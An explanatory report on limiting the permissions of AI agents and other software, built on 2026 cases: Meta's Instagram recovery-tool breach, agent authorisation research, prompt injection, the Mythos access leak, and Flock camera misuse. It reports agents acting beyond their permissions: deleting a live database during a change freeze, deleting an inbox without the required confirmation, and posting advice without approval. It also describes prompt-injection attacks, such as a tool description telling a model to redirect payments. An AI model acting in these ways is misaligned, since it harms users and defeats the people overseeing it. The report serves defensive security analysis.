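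A more thorough reviewer would have checked the permissions of software as well as staff, since least privilege applies to programs too. Even then, HTS might have passed, because an account recovery tool does need permission to send reset links. The problem was a missing condition on that permission, and a list of who holds which permissions may not show the conditions attached to each.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's transactions tie a permission to a specific procedure, so the reviewer can ask a better question, namely which procedure the tool may run. HTS needed a procedure that sends a link to the address on file, but the one it had sent the link to an address the requester supplied. Permission systems for AI agents try to enforce narrow grants like the one HTS needed.

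Monitoring could have caught the misuse much earlier. Meta had a count ready five days after the discovery, so it evidently kept records of the resets that went through HTS. If those records included the destination address, an alert for any link sent to an address not on file would have gone off at the first hijacking. The total of 20,225 accounts over 44 days averages about 460 a day. The number probably surged once the instructions circulated, but even a small fraction of that average would have stood out.

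Meta was already working on related detection. It said in its March announcement that an AI system in early tests had prevented an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a password change and profile edits, each of which would look harmless alone. It did not say whether the system monitored accounts recovered through HTS.

### Meta's fixes and the legal aftermath

On the day it discovered the breach, Meta disabled HTS and cancelled the reset links that HTS had issued through the faulty code path. It then required a security check for every potentially affected account and told users to choose new passwords. It also began reviewing similar recovery tools on its other platforms.

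Meta kept its other AI support products running during that review ("We agreed to leave all products on"), except for one experiment called "IG Forgot Password Chat", according to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw. Whether this was reasonable depends on the cause. If the bug was in a code path that only HTS used, switching off HTS dealt with it. If people could talk the model into misusing its permissions, any similar assistant that Meta had given the power to act might have the same weakness. Meta decided before it had finished checking its other tools for the bug.

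Meta told the attorneys general of California, Maine and Vermont about the breach on 5 June, according to ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026). In a letter to Nebraska dated the same day, Meta counted 37 people affected there. These notices are company disclosures, not findings that Meta broke the law. The Maine entry gives 19 June as the date for notifying users, nearly three weeks after the discovery, and records that Meta offered no identity theft protection.

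Users who want compensation may find a court hard to convince. In January 2026, in an earlier and separate case, federal judge William Orrick in California dismissed a proposed class action by people whose Facebook accounts hackers had taken over and misused. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he found they had not identified any promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken, though he allowed them to try again with more explicit allegations. Instagram users who sued on the same theory would also have to identify a broken promise. Meta's product page advertises that the assistant can "reset your password securely", but that marketing claim may not be part of the contract.

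## Limiting what the AI agent itself may do

Meta's recovery tool had one dangerous permission, and a single rule about addresses on file would have contained it. An AI agent with dozens of tools is harder to contain because nobody can list in advance every step it will take. If an engineer asks an agent why a server is slow, the agent chooses which logs to read, which commands to run and sometimes whom to message. Many organisations give the agent a role, as they would a new employee, or let it work with the permissions of whoever is using it.

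### Why staff roles fit agents badly

Staff roles usually grant more access than any one task needs, which works well enough for people. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind this practice: most employees act in good faith, audits and real penalties deter the others, and people can only do so much in a day. An agent works at machine speed, has no job to lose, and may take steps that its permissions allow but hardly any employee would take.

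Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much exposure remains when an agent has only the permissions of its role. The test used 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments, with each task labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of fifteen. Riskier permissions counted for up to three times as much as minor ones. An agent with only its department's role had 27.9 per cent less exposure than one with all fifteen permissions. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it would need raised the reduction to 84.4 per cent.

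In 21 per cent of the test tasks, the prediction withheld at least one permission that the task needed. That rate is about twice the limit Noyan had set beforehand for a usable system. The exposure score counts those wrongly withheld permissions as a gain, so 84.4 per cent somewhat overstates the reduction in exposure. The figure for roles is less affected by this problem, and it means that a role left more than 70 per cent of the exposure in place.

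Agents do not reliably choose the weaker tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30 per cent of the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's lasting identity.

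Even a single task can involve several permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends it to a client. Permission to read the records does not settle whether the assistant may upload them to an outside service for processing, show the draft to the reviewing agent or send the report to the client. A person in the same job would probably notice that uploading the records discloses them, but for an agent, someone has to write a rule that covers it.

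### Text from strangers

Agents also read web pages, emails and uploaded files written by people who have no permissions. If prompt injection succeeds, as the white text in the bank statement might have in the benefits office example, the agent carries out the writer's instruction with an employee's access.

On 8 December 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The paper compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

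Language models have no such separation. The operator's instructions and a stranger's document reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to instructions, or by marking which parts are data. But David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", whereas programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler.

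The NCSC post therefore recommends using safeguards that are not language models to limit what the system can do. Developers should assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call. They should also log those calls, since attackers often need several tries and the failed ones may reveal the attack. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

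The post also describes a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that has just read an email from a member of the public could then do only what a member of the public can do. This would block the bank statement trick, but it would also stop the assistant from updating the applicant's record from the statement, which may be why the office bought the assistant.

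Few agents come close to this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source agents that run on users' own machines. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, the working text from which the model generates its next step. Pirch and colleagues recommend treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, with limits that hold whatever the model outputs. Instructions in the prompt are not such a limit. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, said that an agent had deleted her inbox although she had told it to confirm with her before acting (NDTV, *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*).

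### One request through a production system

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces limits outside the model. The system controls more than 20 agents that help run network equipment across hundreds of data centres at what the paper calls a major cloud provider. All six authors work at Microsoft.

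Suppose an on-call engineer asks an agent why a router in data centre dc2 is dropping traffic. The rules applied to this invented request come from the paper's examples.

The agent's call carries a compound identity with three parts: a token showing that it acts on behalf of this engineer, the agent's own identity, and the circumstances, such as the incident number and a time limit. If U is the set of things the engineer may do, G the set the agent may do and C the set the circumstances permit, then the agent's effective access A is the overlap:

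*A = U ∩ G ∩ C.*

An agent working for an engineer should be able to do only what both of them are permitted to do. If the engineer may change router settings but the agent may only read them, the agent cannot change them on the engineer's behalf. If the agent may read about every data centre but the engineer is limited to three, the agent can read about only those three. Had the benefits office used this rule, the assistant could not have summarised a neighbour's claim for a caseworker who had no right to open it.

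An authorisation engine, which is ordinary software, then makes six checks. The last five are the system's permission layers.

1. The engineer's token is still fresh and the agent's identity is valid.
2. The caller belongs to a security group that may use the platform.
3. The agent may use this tool. It may, for instance, use the service that holds the network map but not the one that connects to devices.
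4. The agent may use this function of the tool. It may look up a device but not update its configuration.
5. The values in the request are acceptable. A pattern might admit only data centres dc1, dc2 and dc3.
6. The circumstances fit. The incident must still be open, for example, and the request may cover at most ten devices.

A failure at any step ends the request. The lookup in dc2 passes all six steps. If the agent had asked about dc7, the engine would have refused at the fifth step and returned the specific reason, without revealing what else the rules permit. Either way, a log entry that nobody can alter links the action to both the agent and the engineer.

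An agent that concludes the router needs new settings cannot apply them itself, but it can hand the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Changes to production systems need approval from several people, and agents cannot start that approval process.

The formula has no term for whoever wrote the text that the agent reads. If a stranger's words get into the incident description and the agent treats them as an instruction, U is still the engineer's set of rights. Willison's rule would also limit A to rights the stranger has, which would shrink it to almost nothing. Malik and colleagues rely instead on filtering inputs, keeping G and C narrow, and preventing agents from writing to core systems.

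Each team that owns a tool keeps its rules in a policy file. A reviewer must approve every change, which then takes effect within 30 seconds. After the company moved to this arrangement from a central one, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. The arrangement also lets people in many teams widen what an agent may do, whether or not anyone calls them its administrators. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes these teams know enough about security to write correct rules.

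Tying the agent to an engineer also means it can act only while that engineer has an active session, so it may be unable to deal with an incident at night when nobody is logged in.

### Eight months without an unauthorised write

Malik and colleagues report that the system recorded no unauthorised writes over eight months. It blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain higher privileges, took 3.2 milliseconds on average per decision, and wrongly refused 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations. At the reported 450 agent operations a day, that is one or two mistaken refusals daily.

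These are good results, and they come from a system in real use, unlike most proposals in this field. But the people who built the system also evaluated it, and the zero shows only that the engine kept blocking writes to core platforms and network devices, which agents had no permission to make. It doesn't show that agents would have used write access well. A playbook that an agent started after a wrong diagnosis would also count as an authorised write.

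The 47 blocked attempts are a small sample. If each attempt had a 6 per cent chance of getting through, 47 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in eighteen. The attempts may also have been easy to block. Malik and colleagues found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because the model had hallucinated abilities it lacked, and such mistakes are a weaker test than a skilled attacker's attempts. The paper describes no deliberate campaign to break the system, and its count of escalation attempts includes only those the system detected.

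Its scale is also unclear. The abstract mentions thousands of operations a day, but the detailed results give 450 agent operations a day and 1,474 playbook runs for the whole measurement period. The abstract and the results could agree only if each playbook run included a great many operations.

### Three other designs and their tests

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) limits what an agent's tools can access. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and these servers often run with all the rights of the user's account. AgentBound works like app permissions on a phone. Each server comes with a manifest, a list of the kinds of access it needs, and the user approves specific folders and web addresses. The server then runs in a sealed container that blocks all other access.

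Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers and reported that 80.9 per cent were correct. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, but 74 per cent did not reply, so the figure is based on about 17 acceptances and 4 rejections. A comparison with handwritten manifests for 48 servers was more reassuring, with agreement on 96.5 per cent of individual entries. Most of the errors were omissions, which would stop a tool working but would not create a security hole.

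In security tests, AgentBound blocked all nine attacks that tried to reach files or addresses outside the manifest, including one in which a map service secretly redirected its traffic to another address. Its weak point may be the person who approves permissions. Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of permission requests and tend to grant too much.

Du and colleagues, at the AI company Perplexity and two US universities, built RATION to catch harm that accumulates over repeated actions. Restarting a service once may fix it, but an attacker who induces an agent to restart it repeatedly can keep it offline, even though the agent's permissions allow every restart. RATION extracts firm limits from the user's request, such as the only permitted recipient of an email, and blocks any call that breaks them. It also sets softer limits on the number of actions, using the 95th percentile of past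 runs of similar tasks. When an agent reaches a soft limit, RATION holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider.

On the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent, and on the other three it cut the share to 1.4 per cent or less. A rival method that removed tools more aggressively cut the share to 11.2 per cent on the hardest benchmark, but the agent then completed only 27.3 per cent of its tasks under attack, compared with 69.1 per cent with RATION. Each pause raises a soft limit by half, so after five pauses the limit is more than seven times its original value.

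Du and colleagues also let attackers adapt to the defence, a harder test than replaying old attacks. In the telecoms part of the hardest benchmark, attack success rose from 6.4 per cent to as much as 15.7 per cent. Most of the successful attacks exploited the tool descriptions that the model reads. Restoring trusted descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2 per cent. An agent's controls should therefore cover tool descriptions, which whoever maintains the tool can usually edit.

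The third design stays closest to traditional RBAC. Ganie (2025), in *Securing AI Agents*, put a role check and two-step login in front of agents on an industrial platform. Of 200 simulated sessions, 50 contained unauthorised requests. The role check alone blocked 44 of them, and adding two-step login raised that to 49. Ganie does not explain why the role check, which compares a request with a list of permissions, missed any.

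Prompt injection succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts without access control, 6 of 30 with roles, and 1 of 30 with both roles and two-step login. A login code cannot make a model better at telling data from instructions, so the improvement presumably came from keeping attackers away from the agent. The injections were all typed in as queries, but an authorised engineer could also ask the agent to summarise a manual containing malicious instructions, and that attack would pass both checks. Thirty attempts is also a small sample. An attack that works 10% of the time would succeed at most once in nearly a fifth of 30-attempt tests.

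*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the field has no agreed way to judge these designs, and proposes measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks stopped. The four evaluations used different attacks and measures, so the table lists their drawbacks and gaps without ranking them.

| Design | What it limits | Reported cost | What still gets through |
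|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Each call, by engineer, agent and circumstances | 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations refused | Wrong diagnoses that start an approved playbook |
| Bühler and colleagues | Files, addresses and system functions a tool server can reach | A few tenths of a second when a server starts | Misuse of an approved address or function |
| Du and colleagues | Recipients, amounts and total activity in a task | About a third more text processed in the telecoms test | Harm within the user's limits and normal activity |
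| Ganie | Who may ask the agent for what | 23 milliseconds more per request | Instructions in documents the agent reads |

### Permissions the agent needs

Limiting an agent's permissions caps the damage it can do. Bühler and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a live database on Replit, a coding platform, during a freeze on changes. If the agent had lacked permission to delete the database, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

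Limits on an agent's permissions cannot prevent harm that uses the same permission as the job. One malicious tool in the AgentBound tests only provided the time of day, but its description included an instruction to the model to send cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool to another address. AgentBound did not stop this, because the payment tool contacted its intended service. RATION's firm limits could stop such a payment if the user had named the recipient. If the user had asked the agent to find a supplier and pay it, there would be no list of approved recipients beforehand.

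An authorisation rule can use only the information available to it, usually the caller, the operation, its values and the circumstances. When a harmful call and a useful one match on all of these, the rule has to allow both or refuse both. For example, an assistant that is allowed to answer a customer can send that customer a wrong answer, and it will appear in the log as an ordinary reply.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, notes that an agent may be able to approve someone else's access to sensitive data even if it has no access itself. A reviewer who checks the agent's permissions one at a time to see which data each one opens could miss this.

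### Meta's internal exposure in March 2026

In March 2026 an agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure, although it had no power to approve access. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the story, using internal messages and an incident report. After an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval.

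The employee who had asked followed the advice, which was wrong. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, this set off a chain of effects that gave some engineers access to systems they had no permission to see. The systems held large amounts of company and user data. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at over two hours, and Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* puts it at almost two. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

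Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson Tracy Clayton, quoted by NDTV, said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", that a footer marked the reply as automated, and that the engineer who acted on it could have avoided the problem with other checks. A source told The Information that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. According to Meta's internal report, other unspecified issues also contributed, so the advice may not have been enough on its own to cause the incident.

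Clayton's account is fair about the change to access, which a person made, but it doesn't address the posting, which was also an action and which nobody had approved. Meta could have prevented the post with a permission rule that let the agent draft posts but not publish them. The system Malik and colleagues describe might not have prevented the post, because it lets agents write to corporate systems, subject to each tool's policy. An approval step would have helped only if the engineer had spotted the mistake. An engineer who trusted the answer would have posted it, and the employee would have read the same advice.

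In the Instagram breach, the damage was done through the software's permissions. Here the employee used their own, so no limit on the agent would have restricted what the employee did next. Malik and colleagues' read-only agents carry the same risk, because much of their output is advice to engineers who can make changes. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent had needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output.

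The system that changes access is a more promising place for a check. Before applying a change, it could work out how many people would gain access to which data, and require a second person's approval if that number exceeds a set limit. The check would work the same way whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or an old help page. It would slow down large legitimate changes, and the second person would need to review the list of people gaining access as well as the explanation for the change, because the explanation might come from the same bad advice.

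An audit of permissions alone could easily miss the agent's part. If the employee was entitled to make the change, the log would show an authorised person making it, and none of the agent's own permissions would have let it open the data. The agent was connected to the change by a reply on a discussion forum, which an auditor would have to know to read.

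## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, a model limited to approved organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had approved, under a programme called Project Glasswing. This limited who could use the model at all, whereas the restrictions in the earlier cases limited who could change an AI system or what the system could do by itself. About two weeks later, reporters learned that people outside the programme were using the model.

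### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the programme's launch page, attributes Mythos Preview's security skill to its general coding ability, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its flaws. Anthropic did not build the model specifically for security work. By the launch, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about.

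The same skill helps attackers. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, the model turned a set of flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks.

Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But the same article reports that Mozilla had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Mozilla did the patching itself, so its figure is better evidence than Anthropic's own totals.

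Anthropic argues for releasing the model in stages to give defenders a head start, since attackers cannot use flaws that defenders have already fixed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2 June 2026) predicted that many other AI developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release.

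A head start is only useful if people fix the flaws they find. By June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them.

### What the list controlled

The launch page names twelve organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also had access. In June Anthropic added about 150 more to the programme, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most members, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

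Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders cannot check who is on the list.

At first, non-disclosure agreements also kept members from sharing vulnerabilities they found through the programme, according to *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), from the office of Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives who had written to Anthropic to object. In May Anthropic loosened the terms to let members share their findings with security teams at other firms, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.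 The old terms had worked against the programme's purpose, because they could keep companies outside Glasswing from learning about flaws they needed to patch.

The list named organisations, and each organisation did part of the administrator's job by deciding which of its staff could use the model.

### A contractor's access

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Bloomberg relied on documents it had seen and on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal.

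SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) gives a fuller version of Bloomberg's account. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials to access Mythos. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim that the group could use the model.

Other parts of the story come only from the anonymous source. The source said the group had used Mythos regularly since the announcement, but not for cybersecurity, and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so as not to attract attention. If the source was close to the group, they had a reason to describe its behaviour as harmless.

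Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had reached the model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. This statement came early in the investigation, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome.

A review of Glasswing's membership would not have found this problem, because the contractor's employee was not a customer and did not need to be on the list. *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, an AFP report in Daily Sabah, says that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models. Testers need a model before customers get it, so a developer has to give them access by a separate route.

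Members could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three companies were listed as customers but also hosted the service for other members. SiliconANGLE mentions reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also had access. Sandhu and colleagues' warning about caps applies here, because Anthropic capped the number of customers, but evaluators and hosts could have much the same access in a different role.

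The vendor's log might not have helped either. If the group used the contractor's credentials, the log would show a valid login belonging to someone whose job was to query the model. Searching the prompts for attacks would have found little if the group did avoid them. A better sign of misuse would be one login in use from several places at once, or far more use than the evaluation required. Nobody outside Anthropic and the vendor knows whether either checked for this. Anthropic's statement refers only to a report, which suggests the company may have learned of the problem from the press.

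A developer can narrow this route with ordinary precautions, such as giving each evaluator a personal login that works only from the vendor's network, only for the model under test, and only until the test ends. If the group really could use other unreleased models, either the contractor was testing all of them or its access was broader than the job required.

### Whether a list can hold

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". Lindner thought thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely.

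The arithmetic supports this. Suppose that each member has a probability p of letting an outsider in during some period, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak from n members is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

If, for illustration, each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking access, a list of 50 members would have about a 39 per cent chance of a leak and a list of 200 about 87 per cent. A few careless members can account for most of the risk. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need tools like this, and a list that long could not keep every outsider out.

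The reported leak in April came through a contractor, not a member of Glasswing, and the same contractor could have let the group in even if Glasswing had had no members. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture", which comes closer to the cause.

A leak to a few people also does less damage to a staged release than Lindner's comments suggest. Lindner argued that if a random online group could get in, China already had. He was guessing from how easy the access looked and offered no direct evidence. There are no reports that the group obtained the model's weights, so its access depended on a service that Anthropic or the vendor could switch off. Meanwhile, defenders kept fixing flaws that the general public did not yet have a model to find. The case for a staged release therefore still holds after a small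 leak, though it would fail if a capable attacker gained access and kept quiet about it.

### Cathedral's way into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 outsiders found another way into Anthropic's systems through its suppliers, though not into its models. The security startup Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days to break in and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in third-party business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and workplace messages on Slack.

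Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day.

According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post story, Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security and broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with accepted practice. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software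 suppliers better.

Both sides agree on the route, which matters most for access restrictions. Even if Anthropic had tightly restricted its own staff's permissions, the business software would still have been connected to its data. Cathedral's agents had to exploit flaws, whereas the forum group reportedly had a working login. That may be why monitoring caught some of Cathedral's activity, since a break-in usually looks less like normal work than activity on an employee's account does.

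Anthropic disconnected the affected services and restored them once the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that the real measure is independent verification. A supplier's confirmation that it has fixed a flaw is weak evidence if it missed the flaw in the first place.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that anyone could use. Wingrove and Metz (2026) explain in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Fable 5's safeguards sent certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 without some of those safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for approved organisations.

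This meant that anyone who found a good enough jailbreak for Fable 5 could have used some of the skills Anthropic reserved for its members, without a login from any of them. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

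The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) gives other reported triggers: concern about Chinese access to Mythos, and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon was a member of Glasswing and hosted the model. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Anthropic's account of the jailbreak may be accurate, but the company wanted the order lifted.

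A list of approved organisations does not show each user's nationality, so it is not enough to enforce a rule about nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's analysis, explains that under export law, a foreign employee's use of a controlled model can count as an export even if the employer is American. To keep serving only Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every person behind every account, so it switched the models off instead.

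The NSA, a US intelligence agency, lost access to the latest version of Mythos, which it had been using, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Some other organisations kept their access because the directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the industrial security company Dragos and the network company Cisco still had the older Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for the public. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether ENISA had moved to Mythos 5 or lost access for another reason.

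Members also had to apply their own rules. *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, from heise online, reports that JPMorgan Chase cut off access for its staff in Hong Kong. A rule based on location is easier to enforce than one based on nationality, but it does not cover foreign nationals who work in New York.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 back to "certain trusted partners". Nextgov puts their number at around 100, about half of Glasswing's membership. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

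For those weeks, Anthropic did not control its own list of approved organisations. Nobody had stolen an administrator's password, and an audit of Anthropic's internal approvals might have found them all in order. The company says it accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be statutory, transparent and "grounded in technical facts". In August, senators used the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, to ask the administration which public process and standards it used to limit access to advanced models.

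Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that badly needed to test their systems. Nextgov noted that Chinese open-source models were beginning to show similar abilities. This is also an argument against keeping Glasswing small for long, since an approved list delays only people who cannot get a comparable model elsewhere.

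### Access in November 2026

Anthropic still limits access to its strongest security model, but organisations can now apply for it. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, as it stood in mid-November, vetted security teams and life scientists get Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. The public can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. The restriction therefore depends on those safeguards as much as on the vetting.

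Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Some security customers that already had an agreement for Anthropic to store nothing can keep it for now. Anthropic plans to replace that arrangement with automated monitoring of prompts and responses stored on the customer's own systems. Anthropic could then check how these customers use the model, but the customers would hold the records.

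The default 30-day retention period for prompts may also be too short. Meta took 44 days to discover the breach of its account recovery tool. If misuse of Mythos went unnoticed for that long, Anthropic would already have deleted the first two weeks of prompts.

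## Flock's licence plate network, where authorised users and outside agencies were the problem

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells licence plate cameras to police forces, says it keeps its log of officers' searches permanently, whereas Anthropic normally keeps Mythos prompts only briefly. Officers still used Flock's database to follow former partners for months, and outside agencies searched a city's cameras without its approval. Evidence of many of these searches was in the log long before anyone looked for it, but for a time Flock did not log changes to the settings that control who can search.

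### How the network and its access rules work

Flock's cameras photograph vehicles on public roads. Image-recognition software reads each plate and records the make, colour and other features, so an officer can search for a white minivan with bumper stickers without knowing its plate number. The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* reports that the network has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states. Flock says about 7,000 law enforcement agencies and 140,000 active users rely on it.

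Access works in four steps:

1. The leaders of each police agency decide which officers get a login.
2. The agency's Flock administrators choose which other agencies may search its cameras. They can approve agencies one at a time or, where Flock offers it, switch on "statewide lookup" or "national lookup", which open the cameras to every participating agency in the state or the country.
3. An officer types in a plate or a description, usually with a reason. Nobody needs a warrant.
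4. The system logs the search. The log that Macon County in North Carolina published in November 2026 gives the officer's name, the reason, the period searched and the number of agencies' networks covered, according to Livingston, in *Tracking Flock use in a small county*. Some searches covered 6,688 networks.

Agencies can also put a plate on a "hot list", which alerts officers when a camera detects it. In August 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped a woman at gunpoint after one of these alerts. Milwaukee police said one of their employees had failed to remove an outdated entry. Officers can therefore act on hot list entries that another agency controls.

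Every officer with a login has privileged access, since members of the public cannot look up where someone's car has been. The permission does not limit whose car the officer may look up. Only the reason the officer types in connects a search to police work.

### Officers who searched for people they knew

A Washington Post investigation, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing licence plate readers, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet. Within about a week, the Post had confirmed more than a dozen further cases.

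A police officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026. According to FOX 13 News' *Flock adds new guardrails*, he gave reasons such as "Criminal Motor Vehicle Offense" and "Drugs/Narcotics", although she was not under investigation. He reportedly told investigators he wanted to know where his children were while they were with her.

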